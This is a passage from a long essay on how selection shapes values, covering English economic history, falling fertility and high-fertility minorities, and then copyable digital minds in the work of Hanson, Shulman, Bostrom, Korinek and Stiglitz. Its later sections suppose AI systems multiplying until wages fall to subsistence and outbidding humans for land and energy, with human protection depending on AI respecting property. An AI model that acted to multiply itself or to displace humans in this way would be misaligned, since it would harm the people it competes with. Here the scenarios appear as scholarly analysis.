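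Data from Suffolk give a rough idea of how much such a process could achieve. Men who left £500 or more made up 7.9% of one generation, and their sons made up 13.1% of the next. Clark had to guess how many children most of the other men had, because 61% of the first generation left no will. If all the rich men had been thrifty and nobody else had, and every son had taken after his father, thrift would have spread from 7.9% of men to 13.1% in one generation. If only one son in three had taken after his father, and the rest had resembled men picked at random from their fathers' generation, it would have reached only 9.6%. In reality many poor men were thrifty and some rich men were not, so the effect must have been smaller.

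Clark's evidence on inheritance is much thinner than his evidence on numbers of children. In 72 pairs of wills, rich fathers tended to have rich sons, but the sons had inherited their fathers' money. Clark estimates that a rich man's son received about half as much as his father had left, counting the son's wife's dowry. The son could therefore have become rich and had a large family without being any more patient than his neighbours. Clark acknowledges that if men grew rich by luck, or through qualities they couldn't pass on, their extra children would have had no lasting effect on the character of the population.

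It is also unclear whether the richest had a reproductive advantage. Before 1680 the high aristocracy barely replaced itself, largely because so many of its men died violently. Londoners who made wills left too few children to replace themselves, and Clark himself has asked whether the growth of towns reversed the process. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, also counted people who never married or had no children, and concluded that the middle class had the advantage. That would fit a theory about middle-class habits quite well, but it conflicts with the idea of "survival of the richest".

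The timing is another problem for the selection account. Clark thinks the rich were already having more children than the poor in 1250. If this was making the English more industrious, productivity should have risen gradually, yet Bouscasse and colleagues find no growth for the next three and a half centuries. The best-known change in industriousness also looks more like adaptation than selection. By one disputed estimate, the English worked many fewer days a year after the Black Death, when wages were high, returned to their earlier level by the early seventeenth century, and later worked far more. Habits built up slowly by selection would be unlikely to vanish within a generation or two of the plague.

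### A model in which selection reverses

Oded Galor and Omer Moav had already proposed a more formal theory in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002). Parents in their model can use their resources to have more children or to educate each child better. Families differ in how much they value education, and children inherit their parents' preference. While most people are close to subsistence, families that value education more have an advantage, because educated children earn more and can afford larger families. As these families become more common, technology improves faster. Education then pays better, and eventually even families that care little about it begin to invest in it.

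Once people are rich enough that income no longer limits family size, those who care most about having many children have the most, and the preference for education becomes rarer again. In this model, selection does not lock in any values, because the values it favours change the economy that made them advantageous.

The theory fits the long absence of growth better than Clark's does, since a preference could spread for centuries before it had any visible effect. But that delay makes the theory hard to test. Nobody recorded how much parents in 1400 wanted educated children, or how reliably their sons and daughters came to want the same. The model assumes that children inherit the preference and leaves out imitation, although neighbours who saw the benefits of schooling could have educated their own children without being related to anyone who valued it.

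### Different lives on similar incomes

Even where success brought more children, societies differed in what counted as success. Clark cites a study of the Yanomamo of the Amazon, in which men over 40 who had killed someone had fathered 7.0 children on average, and other men 4.2. (The study could not count the children that men would have had if they had not died in failed attacks.) Among the Ache of Paraguay, the best hunters had about 50% more children each year than the worst. Kenyan herders with more cattle married more wives. In England, where kings punished private violence and courts protected property, an aggressive man was probably less likely to leave a large family than a careful farmer.

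Some values also lasted without helping people have children. Catholic and Buddhist monasteries demanded celibacy for well over a thousand years and replaced their members with other people's children. Poor agrarian societies also differed widely in their gods, marriage rules and forms of government. Most people thus stayed poor for several thousand years without their values converging. This may be partly because population pressure was too weak, and values were passed on too loosely, for selection to make them converge.

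### How England got out

Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth to about 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Many economists have credited the revolution with starting this growth by making property more secure. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several possible earlier causes, including the spread of printing, growing foreign trade and Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries' land. None of these was meant to free the country from Malthusian limits; Henry, for example, wanted money and control of the Church.

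Productivity growth alone would probably not have been enough to escape the trap, because population could still have caught up with it. Coal weakened the link between population and poverty. In 1560 it supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales. Most of the rest came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land. By 1850 energy use had grown 28-fold, and coal supplied 92% of it. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the share of output that depended on land fell by almost half over the century to 1860. A growing population therefore reduced wages much less than before, and the same rate of technical progress could support a far higher income. From about 1870 the English rich also began to have fewer children than the poor, which removed the reproductive advantage on which Clark's theory depends.

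## Does the fall in fertility show that selection can be escaped?

Small families soon became common among the English poor too. France had started earlier, and over the next century and a half almost every other country followed. Demographers call the whole change the demographic transition. Before it, women had many children, and many of those children died. Deaths then fell as food supplies, sanitation and medicine improved, but births stayed high for some decades, so populations grew very fast. When births also fell, richer and better-educated people were usually the first to have fewer children.

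The fall in fertility seems to refute Malthus, who expected people to turn any gain in income into more surviving children. The richest societies in history now have some of the smallest families, most of them without government coercion. If people can prefer careers, comfort or a few well-educated children to having many descendants, and still prosper, perhaps competition does not eliminate values that reduce population growth.

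But the transition broke only the link between income and population growth. Selection depends on differences in growth, so it can still act in a shrinking population. If some people still want large families and their children want them too, the share of such people will rise even while the total population falls.

### A world near replacement

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates applied throughout her life. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself where few children die, and slightly more elsewhere. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on *Terra Incognita* (2026), in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate the world's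 replacement rate at 2.20. Using recent birth registrations, they calculate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19, but they concede that the gap is smaller than the possible error in the data.

Some of the lowest fertility rates are now in middle-income countries. According to Qazinform, Mexico had 1.51 births per woman in 2025, Iran 1.35, Colombia 1.01 and Thailand 0.87. At Thailand's rate, each generation would be about 40% as large as the one before. China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, its lowest on record, and Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that its population shrank by 3.4 million that year.

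The world's population is still growing, because the large generations born a few decades ago are now having children and older people are living longer. On present trends, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about nine billion in 2056, nearly three decades earlier and more than a billion lower than in the UN's main projection.

### Why people have fewer children

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the fall in fertility and don't agree on which matters most. Heidi Colleran (2016) reviews the evolutionary ones in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. One is that people evolved to want sex and status rather than a particular number of children, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. Another is that modern jobs reward education, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. People may also copy those in prestigious positions,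 many of whom postponed or gave up having children to get there.

A small family might be a good long-term strategy for leaving descendants if its better-educated children had more surviving children themselves. Colleran found no evidence that they do.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that fertility has fallen because modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also point out that small changes in behaviour can have large effects, because children come in whole numbers. If half of all women have one child fewer, average fertility falls by 0.5 children per woman.

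None of these explanations requires selection to have stopped. Most describe a new environment that people have not adapted to, which leaves open whether they eventually will.

### What inherited fertility would do

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the fall in fertility as a temporary effect of new lifestyles. People in the model inherit preferences from their parents but pick up lifestyles from the people around them. While everyone has a large family, those who would prefer a small one have no example to follow. Once somebody introduces a small-family lifestyle, it spreads quickly and fertility drops. A minority keep having large families, and because their children tend to share their preferences, people like them become more common until fertility recovers.

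In this approach, fertility can stay low if new lifestyles keep appearing that attract even the descendants of people who resisted earlier ones.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, quantified the recovery using the heritability of fertility, which is the proportion of its variation that comes from genetic differences. Heritability was close to zero before the transition, but most estimates for populations that have been through it lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, for example, it rose from almost nothing to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 while fertility was falling. A likely reason is that family size came to depend much more on what people wanted. If so, the changes that let people have fewer children also exposed their wish for children to selection.

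Children come disproportionately from large families. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women have two children on average, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5. Collins and Page used the breeder's equation, which gives the change in average fertility over one generation as

Δ*f* = *h*²(θ − *f*)

*f* is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that children come from, and *h*² is heritability. They assumed that family sizes vary as much as they would if births occurred at random (a Poisson distribution), which makes θ exactly one more than *f*. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation.

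They applied this to countries that had completed the transition and kept the UN's method for the rest. In their projection, world fertility at the end of the century was 2.21 with inheritance and 1.82 without it. Inheritance also raised the projected population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion, and with it European fertility rose to 2.46.

Fertility has continued to fall in many countries where, by this reasoning, it should have been rising for decades. In terms of the Price equation, large families contribute more children to the next generation, but the children have so far moved away from their parents' behaviour by more than enough to cancel the effect. Collins and Page acknowledged that cultural change could delay the rise they predicted.

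It is also uncertain how closely people's fertility resembles their parents'. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early studies of the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Most later studies of developed countries found that the link was stable or growing stronger. However, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s.

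### The Amish and the Haredim

National averages may hide the groups that matter most to selection. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that rejects much modern technology, number roughly 400,000 and have doubled about every 20 years. Amish women have around six children, and 85% or more of those children join the church as adults. Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews in Israel have between six and seven children per woman, and their population grows by about 4% a year. Perhaps one in seven people raised Haredi leaves. Both groups live in rich countries and have access to contraception, so neither wealth nor technology makes small families unavoidable.

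Suppose such a minority makes up 1% of a population and grows by 3% a year, while the majority shrinks by 0.5% a year. The majority starts 99 times as large, and that ratio falls by about 3.5% a year, so the two groups are equal after ln(99)/0.035, or about 130 years. By then the minority has grown about 50-fold and the majority has roughly halved, so the total population is almost unchanged. When growth rates differ this much, a small minority can therefore catch up with the majority without the population outgrowing the planet.

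If a fifth of each generation leaves the minority, and a generation lasts 25 years, the minority's growth falls to about 2.1% a year and it reaches parity in about 175 years. If we also count the leavers as members of the majority they join, parity takes about 190 years. The minority's share then levels off at about three quarters, because its leavers keep replenishing the other group. In this example, selection makes one way of life dominant but never eliminates the alternative.

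Collins's *Heritability of religion and fertility* discusses a model in which a gene makes people more likely to be religious and therefore to have more children. How fast the gene spreads depends heavily on the fertility gap. If religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. If they have only 1.3 times as many, the gene may take several hundred generations to become dominant. When people leave religion, the gene spreads more slowly, but it still spreads because they carry it into the rest of the population.

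*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) uses a model in which parents also decide how much effort to put into passing on their traditions. In the model, fitted to American and world data, groups that have many children and keep most of them in the tradition gain share until the total population grows again. Muslims become the largest religious tradition over ten generations in the simulation.

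All of these calculations assume that the groups' behaviour stays fixed, but the way of life that helps them grow may depend on their remaining small. The Amish refuse to fight, and many Haredi men study religious texts instead of serving in the army or taking a paid job. A country can sustain this when others do the fighting and pay most of the taxes. If Haredim became a majority in Israel, they would have to provide more of its soldiers and tax revenue, and families in which both parents worked and served might have fewer children.

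### Why growth might not return

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed that a population can contain a high-fertility group, with children who tend to take after their parents, and still shrink forever. They counted only women, so that replacement means one daughter each. If women of the high-fertility type have *F* daughters on average, a proportion *p* of those daughters keep the type, and nobody joins from outside, then the type declines whenever

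*p* × *F* < 1

In one of their examples, the high-fertility group also gains members from outside. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% take after them. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25% switch to the high-fertility type. High-fertility women eventually make up about three quarters of the population, but it still shrinks by slightly over 1% per generation. A researcher studying these women would find a strong correlation between mothers and daughters, and might wrongly conclude that growth was about to return.

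The condition does not threaten the Amish at present. Amish women have about three daughters each, so the group would begin to shrink only if it lost more than two thirds of them. The more serious threat to such groups is a fall in *F*. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility had fallen in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. Religious American women still have more children than secular ones, but in both groups completed fertility was about 20% lower among women born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Haredi fertility in Israel is about one child lower than it was in the early 2000s.

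These figures are convincing for large, loosely defined groups whose members watch the same television and attend the same schools as everyone else, but less so for the few groups that deliberately keep outside influences away. One group that stays both fertile and closed is enough for selection to work, and we can learn little from the average trend about whether any group will.

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, two of Arenberg's co-authors, argue in their book *After the Spike* (2025) that long-term depopulation is likely. According to a review quoted by The Dangerous Economist (2025), they calculate that if the whole world had America's fertility rate of 1.6, population would peak at 10.2 billion in 2080 and then fall without levelling off. At that rate each generation is about three quarters the size of the last, so ten generations would reduce ten billion people to under 700 million.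 Spears and Geruso warned in an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper* (2023), that a small population might not survive a disaster that a larger one could withstand.

Their main evidence is that fertility has not yet recovered. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) distinguishes yearly births from the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lifetimes. Yearly figures can rebound when women who postponed having children catch up, or when a government pays people to have them sooner. But where the lifetime figure has fallen to a low level, it has never recovered. In a passage quoted by Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), Geruso and Spears add that birth rates have been falling for as long as good records exist, and are low or falling in both secular and religious populations.

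This is good evidence about the next few decades but weaker evidence about the next few centuries, because a group that starts at 1% of the population and doubles every 25 years barely affects national averages for its first three or four generations. After a century it would make up only about 14% of the population if everyone else merely replaced themselves. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who also expect very low fertility to last, say that AI or a change in the population's makeup could prove them wrong. They think very religious societies will probably be the only ones to keep a fertility rate as high as 1.8.

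### Low fertility as cultural drift

Hanson thinks low fertility shows what happens to a culture when selection becomes too weak. Harmful mutations build up in a species if selection fails to remove them, and he argues that harmful norms can build up in the same way. There used to be thousands of fairly separate societies, and famine, disease and conquest destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Now societies rarely die, and trade and mass media have made them more alike. Their norms can therefore drift in ways that make them less likely to survive, and he regards fertility below replacement as a clear example.

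In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on *Overcoming Bias*, he discusses the common reply that selection will soon end the decline. He thinks groups such as the Amish or Haredim might replace today's dominant cultures, but doubts that this would stop the drift, because a new majority that faced as little selection as the present one could drift too.

In a comment on Overcoming Bias, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 projections accepted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rise back above replacement. He said they had wanted forecasters to account for inheritance as a force against the decline, and that how inheritance interacts with culture needed more study.

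Weak selection can explain why nothing stopped the fall in fertility, but not why fertility began to fall. If norms had drifted without a common cause, fertility should have risen in some countries and fallen in others. Instead, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find a downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and territories. Hanson can answer that the world's elites now share one culture, so its errors appear everywhere at once. But contraception, schooling and paid work for women also spread almost everywhere, and any of them could have reduced births without a drift in norms.

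Competition may even have helped small families spread. Colleran describes a hypothesis in which societies compete for investment, resources and immigrants, those with smaller families do better because they develop faster, and others then copy them. Low fertility would then result from selection between societies, even though it leaves each person with fewer descendants. Like monastic celibacy, such a norm can last as long as people born into other families keep adopting it.

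A norm that is "harmful" in the sense that it reduces a society's numbers may be very good for the people who follow it, particularly women who would otherwise have spent most of their adult lives pregnant or nursing. Hanson's argument is about whether the norm can last, and people could value it highly even if it can't. However, couples who choose their own family size don't thereby choose a shrinking population. Weak selection leaves room for a society to choose collectively, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

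### Brakes that copies may lack

Much of what holds down human fertility has no obvious equivalent for digital minds. Raising a child takes about two decades and a large share of its parents' time, whereas a copy of a trained mind can start work at once, and making it does not interrupt the original's work. An exact copy also shares any wish the original had to make more copies.

In the notation of Arenberg and colleagues, *p* then starts close to one. If each mind makes two lasting copies before it stops running, more than half of the copies would have to give up copying before the type began to shrink. The process could also be much faster. Suppose 1% of a population of digital minds doubles every year and the other 99% make no copies. The two groups would be equal in size in less than seven years, compared with 130 in the human example, and the whole population would then need only about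 twice as much hardware as at the start. A society of digital minds might have a few years to notice that a group is growing and adjust its laws, whereas human societies have had generations to do so with the Haredim or the Amish.

Human fertility fell partly because people imitated successful people with small families. Digital minds that learn from one another might likewise come to admire those who make few copies. But this fashion would have to reach nearly every line of copies, because any line that ignored it would soon outnumber the rest. A line of copies could ignore it more easily than the Amish can ignore the fashion for small families, because it could refuse to learn from outsiders, whereas the Amish have to persuade each new generation to stay.

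The wish to reproduce can also be weak or indirect, as it is in people. An AI system designed without a desire to multiply may not copy itself, however cheap copying becomes, but its owners may copy it. A company that rents out AI workers has a reason to run another copy whenever the copy earns more than its hardware and electricity cost, even if neither the company nor the AI cares about descendants. Higher earnings would then lead directly to more copies, restoring the link between income and population that the demographic transition broke in humans.

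## Would minds that can be copied fall to subsistence income?

If anyone could copy a worker whenever the copy earned more than it cost, the supply of workers would have no natural limit. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what that would do to wages. His workers were uploads, human brains copied into software, which he later called "ems". He assumed that engineers would learn to make them before they understood intelligence well enough to build it from scratch. AI has so far advanced much faster than brain emulation, but the wage argument applies to any workers that are cheap to copy and can do most jobs.

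### Copying until it stops paying

Suppose a mind costs $10,000 a year to run, counting hardware, energy and cooling. Suppose also that when *N* million minds are at work, one more mind adds $100,000/√*N* to yearly output, and that competing employers pay it that much. With one million minds the wage is $100,000, so another copy earns $90,000 more than it costs. Copying stops being worthwhile at 100 million minds, when the wage has fallen to $10,000. If better hardware then halves the running cost, copying resumes until the wage has halved too.

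| Running cost per year | Minds | Wage | Total wages | Income of other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 million | $10,000 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $5,000 | 400 million | $5,000 | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |

Each mind is as well off as before, because its wage still just covers the cost of running it. The improvement has increased only the number of minds, as in Malthus's model, except that this population can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

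The result depends on four premises: a copy does the job about as well as any alternative, hardware stays available at a steady price, somebody keeps making copies until the profit is gone, and nobody stops them.

Hanson argues that the third premise needs only a few willing minds, so it can hold even if few people would want to create a copy of themselves to live at subsistence. If nearly every mind in the example refused to make copies that would earn less than $30,000, copying would pause at about 11 million minds. But if a single mind is willing to make copies that earn $10,000, those copies can fill the other 89 million places. The copies don't need savings, because they can borrow the price of their hardware and repay it from their wages.

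In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) makes the looser prediction that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. At the top of that range, a mind would keep three quarters of its wage after paying for hardware and utilities, leaving a good deal for aims other than survival. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to 30% of possible futures if his assumptions held, and to 10% without assuming them.

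### Which minds get copied

As wages fall, the minds that multiply are capable, accept low pay and value life even when it is hard. Hanson expected investors to speed this up. Lenders want to be repaid, so they would seek out the most capable and pliable minds instead of waiting for the market to reveal them.

He thought that, in the long run, selection would favour whatever brought a lineage the greatest financial return. A love of copying can reduce that return. In the example, every copy beyond the 100 millionth earns less than it costs, so a lineage that keeps copying itself for pleasure becomes poorer and eventually smaller. Leisure survives to the extent that it improves work enough to cover its cost. Fear of death is a disadvantage because it stops a mind from making copies that will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly.

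When wages are near subsistence, small differences in ability decide which minds can afford to keep running. Suppose a mind costs $10,000 a year to run, and one lineage does 10% more work for that cost. Its copies break even when ordinary minds earn only $9,091, which leaves each ordinary mind $909 short of its running cost. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Their members might work 12 hours a day.

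The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that Hanson predicts ems' behaviour from that of ordinary people, while also saying that a tiny, hand-picked sample will supply nearly all the copies. Caplan thinks employers would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He does not dispute the wage argument, but if he is right about who gets copied, selection would narrow the range of values more than Hanson thinks.

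In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers voluntary slaves, minds that like being owned and that employers select for that reason. Hanson, commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, called it fanciful to select for people who would donate everything to an employer, since workers near subsistence have little to donate. He added that most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves do, and that emulated minds could enjoy luxurious virtual surroundings at almost no expense. Another commenter replied that minds indifferent to such comforts would still outcompete minds distracted by them.

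Selected minds might enjoy their work. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging an em's life by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. But competition favours enjoyment only if it improves the work, and Bostrom thinks even consciousness might eventually disappear if it didn't make minds more productive.

### Lineages whose members sacrifice themselves

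Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that the winners would be groups of related copies whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's state when the worker was rested and concentrating, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but a worker that wanted to keep living would try to escape. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

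Willing candidates might not be rare. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view may not mind being deleted if a very similar copy carries on.

Countries could forbid such groups, but Shulman expects that countries allowing them would grow faster and perhaps fight more recklessly. If a first strike destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of the attacker's population, ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

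Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary property and contracts would achieve most of this. A copy could agree, before it existed, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. That requires some acceptance of death but no devotion to a group. He also thinks devotion has a drawback, because a line that keeps returning to one saved state loses what its copies learned in different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge their skills. People in a team or firm share values more closely than people in a nation do, and he expects groups of ems to follow the same pattern, perhaps on a somewhat larger scale.

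Both expect selection to weaken the fear of deletion, but they disagree about whether it would also make members of a line share other aims. If contracts are enough, workers who all accept short lives and low pay could still have very different aims. If selection favours devotion instead, the aims of a few founders could spread to most of the population.

### Who gets the rest of the income?

Subsistence wages don't make everyone poor. In the example, half of all output goes to the owners of land, machines and whatever else the minds work with, and their income doubles when the running cost halves. Hanson argued in 1994 that ordinary people could stop working and still grow richer if they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads. Caplan reports on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed in a conversation that humans could stay well above subsistence while far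 more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running.

A mind with nothing left after paying for its hardware has little power to shape the future, whatever it values. The owners have that power, so it matters more for lock-in whether competition also selects their values, which it could do quickly. Hanson thinks an em economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, an owner who always spent a tenth of their gains on aims other than growth would, after about three and a half years, have less than 5% of the wealth of a rival who started with the same amount and reinvested everything.

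Owners who want a fixed standard of living would lose far less. At that rate of growth, capital earns about 900% a year, so roughly $11,000 could support a household that spends $100,000 a year. This works only if the prices of what the household buys don't rise along with everything else.

### What recent models predict for human wages

The wage argument also applies to people if copies can do their jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, wages converge to the cost of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. That cost is subsistence for a digital mind, but for a human it could be more or less than the price of food and housing, depending on how much computation the job takes. Restrepo expects human wages to stay positive and, on average, exceed today's, even though labour's share of total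 income approaches zero as computing power grows.

*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) predicts instead that the human wage itself falls to zero as machine capital accumulates. But the formula it uses for combining inputs doesn't give this result for the usual range of values. In a version with two inputs, capital *K* and labour *L*, output is (0.5√*K* + 0.5√*L*)². With one unit of labour, raising capital from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 0.5 to 2.75, even though labour's share of output falls from 50% to 9%. Pay falls only if machines are close substitutes for people and both depend on something that stays scarce.

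Other work suggests that machines may not replace people completely. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), some essential physical tasks take so much computation that humans keep doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. Humans keep these tasks permanently only if automating them is impossibly expensive or computing power stops growing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as automation nears completion, if technology raises the productivity of the remaining human work enough or capital grows fast enough. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, another of the reading group's discussions, expects rich people to keep paying for human company, persuasion and encouragement. All three accounts conflict with the first premise, that a copy does the job as well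 as a person, but digital minds could still compete their own wages down in the jobs they can do.

### Competing for land and energy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider what happens if humans can't or don't assert ownership of advanced AI. They describe a "Malthusian race" between two populations, humans and AI systems, that each turn resources into work and into more of themselves. AI systems get better at both, while human biology hardly changes. Korinek's *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) treats the two kinds of agent symmetrically.

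At first most people benefit, because AI systems are productive trading partners and mostly buy things like silicon that humans have little use for. As they multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy, which humans also need. The human population can then fall without anyone starving, if more and more people decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting people with a human "reservation". People already own some of the land and other scarce resources, so rising prices wouldn't harm them if they kept what they needed. But many would sell, because they are less patient than AI systems and because AI systems could earn more from the same resources and so offer more for them. The law might therefore have to forbid such sales and give humans permanent rights to a flow of energy. An income that rose with resource prices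 would serve the same purpose. The proposal would protect people from the effects of falling wages without stopping the fall, but it depends on much more capable AI systems continuing to respect human property.

### Limits on copying

In a passage from his book quoted on Econlib, Hanson gives two conditions for the fall in wages: enough ems are willing to copy themselves, and they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Shulman's superorganisms could break the second condition. The lineage that does 10% more work could stop at about 91 million copies, keep ordinary wages at $10,000 and make about $91 billion a year in profit. It couldn't push wages much higher without attracting rivals.

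Governments could also limit copying, and who benefits depends on how they do it. In the example, an annual licence fee of $10,000 per mind would stop copying at 25 million minds, each earning $20,000. After paying the fee, each mind would still be at subsistence, with only enough to run itself, and the $250 billion in fees would go to whoever issued the licences. If the government instead capped the number at 25 million and charged nothing, each mind could keep the extra $10,000.

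Enforcement would be hard. Hanson thinks it would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. Shulman notes that labour would be a far larger share of business costs than any software is today, so the incentive to pirate a skilled mind would be enormous. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, partly because he expected a ban to delay the change and make it more sudden.

Welfare payments could make the population grow even when extra workers add nothing. Bostrom argues that if every new mind gets a grant from a common fund, the lineages that copy themselves most will multiply until resources run out. They would have less reason to copy themselves if parents had to endow their own copies. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggested treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income. A lineage that kept copying itself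 could then become poor without impoverishing its neighbours.

### Copies with no income of their own

The argument changes little if copies are tools that somebody owns. The owner receives what each copy produces, pays $10,000 to run it, and makes another whenever the new copy would produce more than it costs, so the example still ends with 100 million minds. Hanson predicts that wages will take a growing share of income, while Bostrom predicts that capital, including AI, will take all of it. Part of this disagreement is about how to classify the same income, since an em at subsistence pays its whole wage to the owners of its hardware and energy. Hanson also points out that slavery would bring little profit in such an economy, because a slave would produce hardly more than it cost to run.

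Ownership does change which minds multiply. An em that controls its own copying can refuse to be copied, so the population comes to consist of minds that accept the terms. An owner, though, can copy a mind that would have refused, as long as it works well. Companies already decide how many copies of today's AI systems to run, without paying them anything. An owner might choose to run only contented minds, but if contentment raised the running cost by 10%, owners who didn't care about it would have the same advantage as the lineage that does 10% more work.

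## Would the values that win stop changing?

Easy copying could let competition transform a population of digital minds within a few years. But the values that win may soon be replaced, and if this keeps happening, even intense competition will not have locked in any particular values.

### Four possible outcomes

One type may take over, several may persist in fixed proportions, or types may replace one another in an endless cycle. If several outcomes are stable, early events may determine which one a population reaches.

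The answer depends largely on whether a type grows faster or slower as it becomes more common. Biologists call either case frequency-dependent selection. Suppose type B always grows by 2% a year, and *x* is type A's share of the population.

| Type A's growth per year | Result |
|---|---|
| 3% | A takes over |
| (3 − 2*x*)% | The types settle at half each |
| (1 + 2*x*)% | Whichever type starts with more than half takes over |

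In the second row, being common is a disadvantage. Theft, for example, is profitable when thieves are few and there is plenty to steal. States may also face this disadvantage if weaker ones ally against whichever grows strongest. In the third row, being common helps, as with a language or a technical standard. A small early lead can then become permanent, even if the losing standard would have worked just as well.

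In this kind of model, an endless cycle needs at least three types. In rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to the other. Suppose a type gains 1 from meeting the rival it beats, loses 1 from meeting the rival that beats it, and gets nothing from meeting its own kind. If the population is 60% rock, 30% scissors and 10% paper, paper has a fitness of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, rock 0.2 and scissors −0.5. Paper, the rarest type, therefore grows fastest. As it spreads, scissors recover, and then rock does.

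The product of the three shares, *P* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, shows where this leads. It is largest when each type has a third of the population, and zero if any type has died out. In the replicator equation, each share grows at the type's own fitness minus the average, which gives

d(ln *P*)/d*t* = (*a* − *b*)(1 − 3*q*), where *q* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₃*x*₁

The second bracket is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. If winners gain more than losers lose (*a* > *b*), *P* rises until the three types are equally common. If *a* = *b*, *P* never changes and the cycle repeats forever. If losers lose more than winners gain (*a* < *b*), the swings widen, and in any real population one type eventually dies out. The type it used to beat then takes over. If rock dies out, for example, scissors displace paper.

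### Lizards that play the game

Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three throat colours. Orange males fight for large territories with many females, and they beat blue males, who guard their mates and cooperate with their neighbours. Blue males beat yellow ones, who look like females and sneak into other males' territories. Yellow males beat orange ones, whose territories are too large to guard.

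In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) estimated the payoffs from yearly counts between 1990 and 2013 and from three populations that researchers had started with one colour more common than the others. Each colour did worst when it was common. In average conditions, the population would therefore settle within about eight years at 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow, counted by colour genes.

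The real populations kept swinging every four to five years, because summer heat and crowding changed the payoffs. In many years, the conditions would have eliminated one colour if they had lasted. Populations elsewhere in the species' range have lost yellow seven times and blue twice. Yellow males father most of their young late in the season, and northern summers are too short for that.

A few decades of counts can't establish every payoff precisely, and the model was too simple in assuming one gene variant for each colour. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) traced the three colours to two variants, but still found the rock-paper-scissors contest.

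A balance can last a very long time and then collapse. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (Uller et al., 2026) reports that European wall lizards had three colours for about a million years until a new white-throated type disrupted the system. Someone who had watched the first 900,000 years would have had good reason to think the mix was permanent.

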